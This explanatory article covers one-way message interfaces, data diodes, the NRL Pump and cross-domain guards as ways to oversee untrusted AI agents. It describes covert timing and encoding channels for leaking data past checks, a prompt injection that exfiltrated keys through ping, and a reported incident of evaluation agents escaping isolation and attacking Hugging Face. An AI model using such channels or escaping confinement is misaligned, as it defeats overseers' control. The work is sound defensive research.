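# Narrow one-way message interfaces for overseeing untrusted AI

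## What a narrow one-way interface is and what it is meant to achieve

A narrow one-way interface is a restricted connection between an AI system and everything it could affect. The system can act only by sending messages of a few fixed types, and it gets no reply on the same link. The messages go into a record that the system cannot alter, and another program or a person acts on them later. This design is meant to make oversight manageable by giving the overseer a short list of simple things to check. The overseer can be a person, a program or a second model that inspects the messages and can stop them. Most of the ideas come from computer security in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

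Suppose an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) has the job of reading bug reports and proposing changes to a program's code. Hempel, Loose and colleagues observe in *KAIROS* (2026), a paper about a monitor for coding agents, that developers routinely give such an agent the code repository, a shell (a command line that can run any program on the machine) and a network connection. These let the agent reproduce the bug, install a missing library, and write and test a fix, but they also let it publish a package or send a file to a stranger. An overseer who wants to know what the agent might do next has to consider every program it could write and run.

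A restricted version of this agent has no shell or network access. It still reads the reports and the code, but it can only send messages with three fields: one of 16 standard repairs (such as adding a missing check for an empty value), one of 4,096 files, and one of 1,024 lines. In the evening, a programmer or a separate repair tool collects the messages and makes the repairs. These are typed messages, in which every field must match a declared format. A comment box would allow free text, which can be any string. The restricted agent is much less useful because it cannot run tests or write unusual fixes, but it has a finite set of possible messages, and a person can read any one of them in a few seconds.

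### Reasons for distrust

The agent may misread the bug report and name the wrong file. It may fall victim to prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Anyone who can file a bug report can attempt this. The agent may also have aims that its developers never intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from universities and companies including Google and Nvidia, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted whichever of these problems arises, and enforce the rules outside it. Operating systems handle ordinary programs the same way.

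How strong the protection has to be still depends on the cause. A mistake does not adapt to the checks, but an adversary who injects instructions can reword them and try again. A model with its own aims is harder still to guard against, because it sees the whole task, may send thousands of messages, and can encode what it passes on. In Hempel and colleagues' design, for example, the monitor tracks where each piece of data came from, which relies on the agent not deliberately disguising the data. For an agent that does, they promise only that its effects cannot leave without passing the monitor.

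In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, broke out of their isolation without an outside attacker. They got out through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers in the field of AI control design safeguards on the assumption that a model may work against its overseers.

### Five properties

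The restricted bug-fixing agent's interface combines five properties. Engineers can build each one without the others, and often do, so it helps to know what each achieves.

Complete mediation means that every effect an agent has passes through the checked interface. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it among eight design principles and treats it as the main foundation of any protection system. The other four properties do little without it, because an agent with a strict message format can still bypass the interface if someone forgot to remove its shell access. Mediation lets the overseer check every message, but it does not determine which ones to allow.

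The component there is a reference monitor, an idea Anderson (1972) set out for the Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. His example of failure was a Honeywell mainframe. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even while working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. The US government's current catalogue of security controls includes the same three requirements, reproduced in CSF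 Tools' *AC-25*.

Narrowness helps most with Anderson's demand for a small mechanism, because code that compares three numbers with three ranges fits on a page. His demand that the system always invoke the check is harder to meet with agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that a policy enforced only on an agent's tool calls can leave gaps. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a script that the agent writes and then runs, which such a policy cannot reach. They instead put their monitor at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts both appear as the same file and network operations.

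A single unchecked command can be enough to leak secrets, as a real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed. An instruction hidden in a code file told Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out using ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. The keys were sent as part of the address that ping looked up. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran ping without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which describes the attack, attributes it to excess privilege and uncontrolled information flow. For an overseer, the effect was the same as a missing check, because the message containing the keys never went through the approval step.

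Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a typed call names an operation and its arguments, so the receiving service can verify who sent it, reject anything malformed and record the request. They also point out that an argument can be valid but wrong, and that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to something nobody would have permitted. For example, if the bug-fixing agent proposes deleting line 212 of a file, the call is correctly formatted whether that line is dead code or the password check.

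A one-way link carries information out of the agent and returns nothing, not even an acknowledgement. Hardware links called data diodes enforce this physically. The agent cannot use the link to probe the checker, see what it rejects and adjust, and nobody can use the link to send the agent instructions. Making the link one-way does not restrict what the agent sends, and it does not affect other channels. The bug reports still reach the agent by another route, and if the programmer answers the agent's messages in the bug tracker that the agent reads, the agent gets feedback there.

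An append-only log preserves the evidence because the agent can add entries but cannot change or remove them. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the general idea as "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, which a thief can easily break into, but not without leaving damage that the next user will see. They thought the idea suited computers badly, because a break-in seldom leaves physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the traces. An append-only log addresses the second problem, but someone must still be able to read the traces. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that auditing logs works only if the audit can establish what happened.

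Delaying execution gives the overseer time and sometimes evidence. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent follows a setup guide written by an attacker and installs a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits a change to the repository. Installing a hook is also part of the setup for many honest projects, so refusing would break ordinary work. Their monitor stages the new file in a copy that only the agent sees and lets the agent continue. At the next commit, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor refuses that request and, because of this evidence, discards the hook too. Some effects cannot be delayed. If the agent needs the content of a web page, somebody has to allow or refuse the request before the agent can continue, a problem the bug-fixing agent avoids only because it never needs an answer.

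More time also doesn't help an overseer who cannot judge what is waiting for review. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can meaningfully review a model's code changes to a complex system in real time, because even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. This is a reason to have the model propose small, standard repairs, and it suggests how much the interface must be restricted before its messages are easy to judge.

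### The confinement problem and covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass that data to the program's owner. He called the task of constraining such a program the confinement problem. Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve it, but Lampson thought this impractical because almost any useful program needs the operating system. He spent most of the note on the leaks that remain possible when a program may call others.

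Some ways for a program to leak data are obvious, such as writing it into a file that the program's owner will read later or sending a message to a process that the owner controls. Others are less obvious. The owner has to see a bill for the service, and the program can encode data in the amounts. If two programs cannot open the same file at once, one can send a signal by opening and closing it in a pattern while the other keeps trying to open it. A program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program can read the signal from how slowly the machine is running. Lampson sorted these channels into storage that both sides can reach, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information.

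The bill is the closest precedent for the typed message. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much stronger measures. To close covert channels completely, he proposed letting the customer dictate how the program appears from outside, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. Customers who could accept some leakage could instead limit how much the channel can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones would reduce performance unreasonably.

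Later writers changed what "covert channel" covers. Here it means any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, including a choice between two messages that mean the same to the recipient. Timing is the standard example. Shmatikov writes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that such a channel works by "when something happens (rather than what)".

A system can be proved secure and still contain these channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, his 1999 retrospective, Millen recalls having just proved that the core of an operating system satisfied its formal security model. The system's designer then explained how a high-security program could signal to a low-security one by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but the model did not include the quota. Millen also reports that when a workshop asked whether anyone had exploited covert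 channels in earnest, the eventual answer was simply "Yes." Hempel and colleagues leave covert channels out of their threat model. That is a common and reasonable choice for a system that has to support ordinary coding work, where an agent can write the same program in many ways.

### Counting what a message can carry

A narrow interface lets an overseer calculate Lampson's ceiling. A field with *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, because each bit halves the remaining options. The numbers of options in separate fields multiply, so their maximum bits add. The bug-fixing agent's fields allow 16 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 2⁴ × 2¹² × 2¹⁰ = 2²⁶ combinations, so each message carries at most 26 bits.

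| What the agent can choose | Options | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 16 | 4 |
| File | 4,096 | 12 |
| Line | 1,024 | 10 |
| The whole typed message | about 67 million | 26 |
| A comment of 500 characters, from 26 letters and a space | 27⁵⁰⁰ | about 2,380 |
| The second of the day at which one message leaves | 86,400 | about 16 |

One short comment can carry about ninety times as much information as the rest of the message. Designers tend to add a comment field for convenience, but it affects the interface's security more than any other part of the format.

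The 26 bits are an upper limit, reached only if the agent can fill in the fields however it likes and somebody who sees the message knows the code. An agent that also has to be right about the bugs can encode less, because most of the 67 million possible messages would be obvious nonsense. But the limit is per message, so ten messages a day can carry 260 bits, and their order can carry nearly 22 more unless the checker sorts them before passing them on.

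If the agent may send its one daily message at any second, its choice of when to send can convey up to 16 bits to anyone who sees the message leave. The checker can prevent this by holding whatever has arrived until a fixed time each day, such as six in the evening. Any copy of the log that the recipient can read must also omit the arrival times, which would leak the same information.

However, even a leak of a few bits can do serious harm. Saltzer and Schroeder counted 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, so identifying one takes less than 19 bits, and a single typed message has more than enough room for that. Millen made the same point about rates. The Orange Book, the US government's old standard for secure computers, suggested that a leak of 100 bits per second should count as high, but even one bit per second would leak a 512-bit encryption key in under nine minutes. Our agent would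 need 20 messages to leak that key. At one message a day, that would take almost three weeks, which leaves time to change the key.

A small message can also do damage without carrying a secret or involving an accomplice. For example, a one-bit field that means "install this update" or "don't install it" can take down a hospital's computers if the recipient acts on it without further checks. A cap on the number of bits limits how much information gets out, but the harm a message can do depends on what the recipient does with it.

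### Measuring attacks and lost work

Restrictions also reduce how much work an agent gets done. The usual benchmark for measuring this is *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill that is stored in a file. Pairing these with attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, gave 629 security cases. In each case, the attacker's instructions are planted in material that the agent will read during the task. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated bank or mailbox to decide whether the task and the attack succeeded, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

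This gives three measures. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. In 2024 the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases.

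Those numbers are now out of date, and the recent ones need careful reading. The benchmark has grown, so scores from different years may not rest on the same cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of task and attack, according to *SecOPD* (2026). *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's stock attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence in place. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated by AutoDojo still got past the filter 8.2% of the time.

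A model's score can also depend on where the malicious text is placed. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the same malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% on Gemini-3-Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% on GPT-4.1.

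For narrow interfaces, AgentDojo's most important bias is in its tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 original tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds, and that the average task takes about three and a half steps. A design that fixes the permitted actions in advance will therefore seem to limit the agent less on AgentDojo than it would in a real office. AgentDojo also tests only injection, so a good score is no evidence about how a design handles a model that uses covert channels for its own aims.

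Even so, the benchmark can show how much refusing actions reduces task completion. On its tasks, at least, agents completed far more when the monitor held doubtful actions for a later decision than when it refused them. With no defence, the agents that Hempel and colleagues tested on AgentDojo completed 82.7% of ordinary tasks, and 47.0% of attacks on them succeeded. With a strict version of the monitor, which refuses any action not clearly allowed under its written policy, they completed 42.7%. With the full version, which holds doubtful actions and asks a language model about them later, they completed 85.1%, and 2.7% of attacks succeeded. The strict version was no better at stopping attacks, beyond the noise between runs.

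### Five tests for a design

Whether an interface of this kind helps an overseer comes down to five questions:

1. Is every effect covered, or does some path go round the check, as ping did?
2. Can the overseer understand a message well enough to tell a good one from a bad one that has the same form?
3. Can the overseer act in time, before the effect becomes irreversible?
4. What still gets through, counting the timing and order of messages as well as their contents, and what could a recipient do with it?
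5. What work is lost, either because the agent can no longer do it or because the answer comes too late to be useful?

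## Data diodes and the problem of the missing reply

A data diode is a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use diodes to bring data into classified networks, and nuclear power plants use them to send readings out without letting anybody send commands in. A diode gives a firmer guarantee than other one-way channels because it does not depend on correct software. But the sender never finds out whether a message arrived, and most of the engineering around diodes deals with that problem.

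### How the hardware works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a light source and a light detector at each end, with one fibre for each direction. A data diode leaves out the return fibre. Story and den Besten (2026) built one for about $70, as they describe in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*. They used two media converters, which turn the electrical signals on a network cable into light and back, and a splitter, which divides one beam between two fibres. Half of the sender's light goes to the receiving converter. The other half loops back to the sender's own detector, because the sending converter will not transmit until it detects incoming light. They covered the receiving converter's light source with electrical tape.

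An attacker who took over the computers on both sides could stop the transfer or send rubbish forward, but could not send anything back, because no light source feeds a fibre in that direction. A firewall cannot guarantee this, because an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can change its rules. Some products sold as diodes also enforce the direction in software. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) warns that such products are more complex than hardware diodes and therefore harder to trust. The point is sound, although NCC Group had a commercial interest in making it, as its Fox-IT business sold hardware diodes.

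The diode's guarantee covers only its own link. In their laboratory, Story and den Besten also joined the two computers with an ordinary network cable, so that one could control the other during the tests, and connected both to the campus network. Those connections were sensible for an experiment, but in a power plant they would make the diode pointless. Whoever installs a diode still has to find every other cable, radio and USB stick that crosses the boundary to achieve complete mediation.

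### What stops working without a reply

Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange messages to set up a connection before any data moves. The receiver then acknowledges what it gets, and the sender resends whatever goes unacknowledged and slows down if the receiver falls behind. None of this works over a diode. The sender can't even find the receiver in the usual way, which is to send a request over the local network for the machine with a given address and wait for a reply. Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address by hand.

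The usual solution is to put a proxy (a program that stands in for another) on each side of the link. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper about connecting old industrial control systems to modern power grids, describes a gateway that works this way. A program in the plant opens a normal TCP connection to the nearby proxy, which sends back the replies the program expects. The proxy repackages the data, adds error correction and sends it across the one-way link. A second proxy then opens its own TCP connection to the destination and delivers the data.

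The plant's program does get an acknowledgement, but this only means that the nearby proxy has the data. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, in *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, encountered this problem with a gateway that answered on the destination's behalf. The sender could send the gateway many kilobytes before the destination refused the connection, and that data would never be delivered. A proxy also can't help a program that needs an unpredictable answer, such as the result of a database search.

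The lack of a "slow down" signal causes more data loss than faults in the fibre. Story and den Besten sent 125 megabytes of random data across their diode thousands of times in each of many configurations. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets (the small pieces a network divides data into) were lost because the receiving program did not collect them fast enough and its buffer overflowed. With netcat, a common tool that has no protection against loss, only 93.89% of transfers arrived intact.

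A small custom program completed all 10,000 transfers when it was limited to half the link's speed. Each transfer took 2.45 seconds, compared with 1.31 seconds at full speed, where about one in 2,000 failed. But when the receiving program used a single thread both to collect packets and to write them out, only a third of transfers succeeded at half speed, compared with more than 99% at full speed. Since the receiver cannot report failures to the sender, an engineer has to find a safe speed by testing beforehand, and that speed may no longer be safe if the receiver gets busier.

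### An example of loss and redundancy

Suppose a file takes 10,000 packets and the link loses one packet in 10,000 at random. The chance that every packet arrives is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the sender transmits every packet twice, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in 100 million, and the chance that the file is incomplete is about one in 10,000.

This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but in practice they come in clusters. Story and den Besten saw as many as 80 packets in a row disappear. If the sender transmitted each packet twice back to back, a gap of that length would destroy both copies of about 40 packets. Their transfer program, pydiode, sends 100 different packets and then the same 100 again. If the gap starts at packet 61, it removes packets 61 to 100 from the first round and 1 to 40 from the second, so every packet still arrives at least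 once. Any gap of up to 100 packets is harmless, but a longer one may destroy both copies of some packets, and a few of their Linux trials lost up to 109 packets close together.

Forward error correction needs fewer extra packets than sending everything twice. The sender adds packets calculated from the others, and the receiver uses them to work out what is missing. In the simplest case, the sender transmits the numbers 5 and 7 and their sum, 12. If the 7 is lost, the receiver subtracts 5 from 12. One setting of a program called UDPcast adds 16 repair packets to each group of 128, so the receiver can rebuild any 16 lost from that group. For our file this means 1,250 extra packets instead of 10,000. If the sender assigns packets to eight groups in turn, a gap of 80 packets removes only ten from each group. Story and den Besten found that this setting was not fully reliable at any speed they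 tried, though some other settings were. The fastest reliable program in their tests, lidi, also used error correction, and pydiode was 46% slower.

The receiver puts the packets in order by their sequence numbers. At the end, pydiode also sends a digest, a short value calculated from the whole file, so the receiver can check its copy. If the copy is wrong, the receiver can raise an alarm on its own side, but somebody has to walk over or phone to get the file sent again. Redundancy doesn't help if the receiving computer is switched off.

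Repetition creates a further problem when messages are commands. If the bug-fixing agent from the previous section sends "delete line 212" twice for safety and the repair tool obeys both copies, it deletes two lines. The tool has to recognise the second copy by its sequence number and discard it. The sending proxy should assign that number, because the agent could hide information in a number it chose itself.

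### Facing outward or inward

NCC Group distinguishes between diodes that protect assets and diodes that protect secrets. To protect an asset such as a power station, the diode faces outward. Temperature and pressure readings flow to the office network, but a criminal who takes over that network cannot send a command to a valve. The diode does not protect the plant's data, since any of it can leave. This suits a plant where a false command could cause an explosion and a leaked temperature reading would do little harm.

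A diode used to protect secrets carries data only into the classified network. The network can receive news, maps and software updates, but even a spy's program running inside it cannot send anything back over the link. The updates may, however, contain malicious software. An attacker cannot steer such a program once it has passed through the diode, but the program can still delete files or corrupt results by following instructions built into it.

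Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, propose an inward-only AI terminal. It runs a model on its own hardware, receives data by satellite, television or radio broadcast or through a data diode, and has no network connection for replies. Its output leaves optically, within sight of the device. They argue that a remote attacker has no network route to the terminal, and they have filed a patent application on parts of the design.

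They also concede that the broadcast could still carry harmful input, including files that exploit a flaw in the decoder and updates that corrupt the model. They would have the terminal reject any data without a valid cryptographic signature, but the terminal must then trust whoever signs. A signature proves who approved a document, but if a hospital signs and broadcasts a patient's letter without noticing the instructions somebody hid in it, the model will read a prompt injection that carries a valid signature. The attacker may be far away and never touch the network, so the claim that no remote attack is possible is narrower than it sounds.

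### Rules for power stations and factories

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation 10 CFR 73.54, adopted in 2009, requires nuclear plant operators to protect the computers that handle safety, security and emergency response against cyberattack. The regulation does not mention diodes, but Regulatory Guide 5.71, which sets out one way of complying, in practice gives operators a strong reason to buy them. The guide divides a plant's systems into levels and places the safety and security systems in level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only outward from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, and a computer at a less protected level may not start a communication with one at a more protected level. Operators can propose another method, so US law does not require diodes.

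For other industries, SP 800-82, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), presents one-way gateways as an option for the boundary between a plant and its office network. France has been stricter. In 2013, a working group led by its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, permitted only one-way technology, not firewalls, for connecting the most critical industrial networks, such as railway switching, to less critical ones.

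Governments have since applied similar thinking to AI. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators to push the data or summaries an AI system needs out of the plant, or pass them through an intermediary, without giving the system lasting access into the plant. In January 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommended that industrial connections of every kind start from the plant's side where possible.

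This is weaker than a diode because when a computer in the plant opens an ordinary connection, replies travel back along it, and a malicious reply can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. But the arrangement suits much of what plants want from AI. A model that predicts when a turbine bearing will fail can run outside on copied sensor readings, and an engineer can read its prediction and decide whether to replace the bearing. The time the engineer takes to read it hardly matters for maintenance, though it would be a serious problem if the model had to adjust the turbine every second.

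### The Pump: letting a little information back

In the early 1990s the US Naval Research Laboratory looked for a way to deliver messages reliably into a secret network without opening a wide path out of it. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) begins with two methods already in use. In one, the secret side collected messages from the open side's memory at intervals, but the open side received no signal that it was safe to delete a message. In the other, the open side wrote into the secret side's memory without receiving a reply, as over a diode, so it could not detect an error or a crash. Reliable delivery requires an acknowledgement because the sender has to keep each message until its arrival is confirmed.

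A malicious program on the secret side can leak data through the timing of acknowledgements, even though their content is always the same. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) describes a program that makes each acknowledgement arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds. An accomplice on the open side can read the shorter delay as a 0 and the longer delay as a 1.

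The leak rate depends on how many different signals fit into a given time. Every signal lasting *k* milliseconds ends with a wait of either one or two milliseconds, so the number of signals is N(*k*) = N(*k* − 1) + N(*k* − 2). This gives the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 for one to five milliseconds. Each term is eventually about 1.618 times the one before, so every extra millisecond adds log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits. At nearly 700 bits per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in three-quarters of a second. If the program can also use longer waits, the limit rises to one bit per millisecond. In general, the limit is 1/*O* bits per unit of time, where *O* is the shortest time in which an acknowledgement can arrive.

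A gateway with a buffer helps at first, because it can acknowledge each message as soon as it has stored it. But the malicious program can let the buffer fill up by not collecting messages. After that, the gateway can accept a new message only when the secret side takes an old one, so the secret side controls the timing of the acknowledgements again.

The Pump is a gateway of this kind that also controls when it acknowledges:

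1. The open side sends a message and waits.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer with *n* places. It keeps a running average of how long the secret side took to acknowledge its last *m* messages.
3. The Pump waits for a random time, chosen so that the open side's average wait roughly equals that running average, and then acknowledges the message.
4. Meanwhile, it passes stored messages to the secret side and deletes each one when the secret side confirms it.

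Matching the average rates keeps the buffer from filling up and avoids wasting capacity. If the open side got acknowledgements faster than the secret side took messages, the buffer would fill and the leak would return. If it got them more slowly, both sides would be idle while the buffer still had room.

The random delays follow an exponential distribution, in which longer waits are rarer but always possible. A distribution with a maximum would be unsafe. If the random part of the delay could never exceed ten milliseconds, for instance, the malicious program could hold back its acknowledgement for longer than that, and the accomplice would know for certain that the wait was deliberate.

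A malicious program can still signal by changing the average, but it must slow many acknowledgements to send one bit, and the slow ones stay in the average for a while afterwards. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the worst-case leak falls from 1/*O* to 1/(*nO*) if the average covers at least as many messages as the buffer holds. With a minimum *O* of 1 millisecond and a buffer of *n* = 100 messages, the limit drops from 1,000 bits per second to 10.

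Ogurtsov and colleagues, who built and tested a Pump at the University of Arizona, were not convinced by this limit. Kang and Moskowitz had analysed three attack strategies, and for the most complicated one they had estimated the limit by judgement rather than proved it. Somebody might find a better strategy. The running average is also a many-bit number that influences every acknowledgement leaving the secret side.

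Kang and colleagues reported that the Pump's throughput matches that of a plain gateway that stores and forwards messages. Ogurtsov and colleagues measured the Pump as 10% to 12% slower, but a malicious program was delaying acknowledgements during their test, so the two results can both be right. In their tests, using any gateway reduced throughput much more than replacing the plain gateway with the Pump. On 66-megahertz computers with no malicious program, a direct connection carried 180 kilobytes per second and the plain gateway carried 30. Their plain gateway leaked about 33 bits per second, far below the theoretical limit, because TCP often acknowledges several packets at once, which blurs the timing.

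Their version, the Quantized Pump, has a leak that is easy to calculate. Every *T* seconds, its secret half sends exactly one bit to its open half, meaning either "acknowledge a little faster" or "a little slower". If nothing else connects the two halves, the leak cannot exceed 1/*T* bits per second, whatever an attacker does. But the Pump reacts slowly when the secret side stops accepting messages, so it needs a buffer for those that keep arriving. If the sender's maximum rate is 100 kilobytes per second, and a bit sent every ten seconds changes the rate by 10 kilobytes per second, the buffer never needs more than 5.5 megabytes.

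| Return path | Most it can leak, in bits per second | Time to leak a 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway with immediate acknowledgements, 1 ms minimum | 1,000 | about half a second |
| Pump with a buffer of 100 messages, by Kang and Moskowitz's estimate | 10 | about 51 seconds |
| Quantized Pump, one bit every ten seconds | 0.1 | about 85 minutes |
| Data diode | 0 | never |

Even a Pump that cuts the leak rate a hundredfold could reveal a key within a minute. Moskowitz and Kang therefore argue in *Covert Channels* that a channel's capacity is not enough to judge its danger.

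Kang and colleagues built a prototype that relied on TCP's own acknowledgements, and it could delete a message before the receiving application had saved it. They concluded that the Pump has to wait for confirmation from the application, or from a proxy written for that application. Looking back after more than ten years, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck also described difficulties manufacturing and certifying the device.

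### Which way a diode should face around an AI

An AI agent needs to receive its task and material and to deliver a result. With only an outward diode, nobody can send it new instructions, but it also gets no new bug reports, and it can send out any secret or harmful command. With only an inward diode, it can read everything it is sent but can deliver results only to a person looking at a screen. An inward diode is safer for an untrusted model, because even if an attacker fully controls the model, it can only mislead the person reading its output. But the model can then do only as much work as that person has time to read and act on.

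If a system needs traffic both ways, NCC Group recommends separate diodes for incoming and outgoing data, with strict content checks on each path. Together, the two diodes form a loop, so the physical guarantee no longer applies to the system as a whole. The Singapore company ST Engineering has combined several diodes into a gateway that carries ordinary two-way web traffic. The arrangement is still useful because each direction has its own checkpoint, where an overseer can apply different rules and delays.

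For the bug-fixing agent, the incoming diode could deliver the code and the day's bug reports every morning, and the outgoing one could carry only the three-field repair messages. The agent could not ask for a missing file, so somebody would have to send in everything it might need. A stolen password could still leave inside the 26 bits. The diodes would stop anything else from leaving over those two links, and any other protection would have to come from the repair tool.

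It sometimes makes more sense to put whatever needs protection behind the diode and leave the AI outside. A model that predicts bearing failures, for example, can have internet access and every tool its developers want, because none of this lets it send a command into the plant.

### Would a diode have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a concrete test case. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

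In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta claims that diodes would have blocked the attack at every stage. Dutta is a marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells diodes. Dutta proposes keeping the agents in an environment with no physical path out and sending approved software and data in through a diode.

The central part of this claim is right. Agents with no physical connection to the internet could not have attacked a company over it, however many software flaws they found. A complete air gap would also have prevented the attack, because the protection comes from having no outward connection. Unlike an air gap, the diode lets people send in software without creating a way out.

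"Every stage" is too broad, however, because a diode at the outer edge does not separate the agents inside, which could still communicate through any shared equipment and work together against the test. Dutta also suggests keeping the original test data in a protected zone and sending only copies to the agents. This would stop the agents from altering the original, but they could still read any answers in the copies. Someone would have to remove the answers first, because a diode does not inspect what it carries.

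The diode would also have stopped some legitimate work. OpenAI's agents had permission to install software packages. Behind a diode, they could install anything that staff had already approved and sent in, but an agent that found a package missing could not request it. Staff would have to either predict which packages thousands of agents might need, or send in a very large collection and keep it up to date. That burden looks tolerable for this test, which asked agents to exploit known flaws in software that the testers supplied. A diode would interfere much more with a coding agent that looks up current documentation or publishes its changes.

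The model also has to run inside the sealed area. An agent works by sending a command to its test computer, reading the output and choosing the next command, so the link between the model and that computer must run both ways. If the model ran on servers outside the sealed area, a diode between those servers and the test computer would stop the agent from working. OpenAI would have had to seal off the servers as well, including from the rest of the company.

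Researchers need the results, and without a path out, somebody would have to go in and read them. An outgoing diode would be more convenient, but if it carried complete transcripts, the agents could put whatever they liked in them, including text written to manipulate a model that reads them later. Sending only a pass or a fail for each task would limit each result to one bit, but the researchers would have to go inside to find out how an agent had passed.

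## Guards between classified networks

A cross-domain solution is a system that lets selected information pass between networks with different levels of security, such as a secret military network and the internet. The guard is the part that inspects the content and either passes or blocks it. Engineers began building guards in the late 1970s, so governments have decades of experience using machines to screen messages from untrusted senders.

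A diode can't do this job because it carries a malicious file as readily as a harmless one. The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommends diodes as components in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) but warns against relying on one without further checks. Where data flows both ways, an attacker can send in a program that collects secrets and passes them out along the return path.

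### From retyping to automatic release

For a long time, people moved most messages between classified networks by hand. Loughry (2014), in *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, describes an operator with two teletypewriters who read each message from one network and retyped it into the other, sometimes with changes. This lasted until the early 1990s, when it proved too slow for the large coalition fighting the first Gulf War. Some commanders bypassed the rules that kept the networks apart, and secrets ended up on the wrong networks. The military responded with Radiant Mercury, which Loughry calls the first automated cross-domain device.

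Putting a slow check in front of AI agents could lead to the same kind of workaround the commanders used. If the check delays urgent work, the people it is meant to protect may connect the agent some other way, and the overseer would then no longer have complete mediation.

Loughry also points out that these systems exist to break security policy in a controlled way. Normally, information must never flow from a secret network to a less secret one. But a warship's crew on a secret network may have to tell an ally where the ship is, so somebody has to write down exactly which exceptions the guard may allow.

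### One document's route through a guard

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a pattern for importing data in which one component transforms the data and another verifies it. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, a page advertising file-cleaning software, describes a version in which software transforms the data and a chip verifies it.

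Suppose a weather office on an open network emails a Word document to planners on a secret naval network. It contains two paragraphs of forecast, a table of wind speeds and a satellite photograph. A guard of this type would handle it in four steps:

1. **End the protocol.** A server on the open side receives the email, completes the connection and takes out the document. The original network packets go no further, so an attack hidden in their headers stops here.
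2. **Rebuild the content.** Conversion software opens the document and copies what it finds into a simpler format, with the text as plain characters, the table as rows of numbers and the photograph as a grid of colour values. The simpler format has no place for macros (small programs inside a document) or embedded files, so these disappear.
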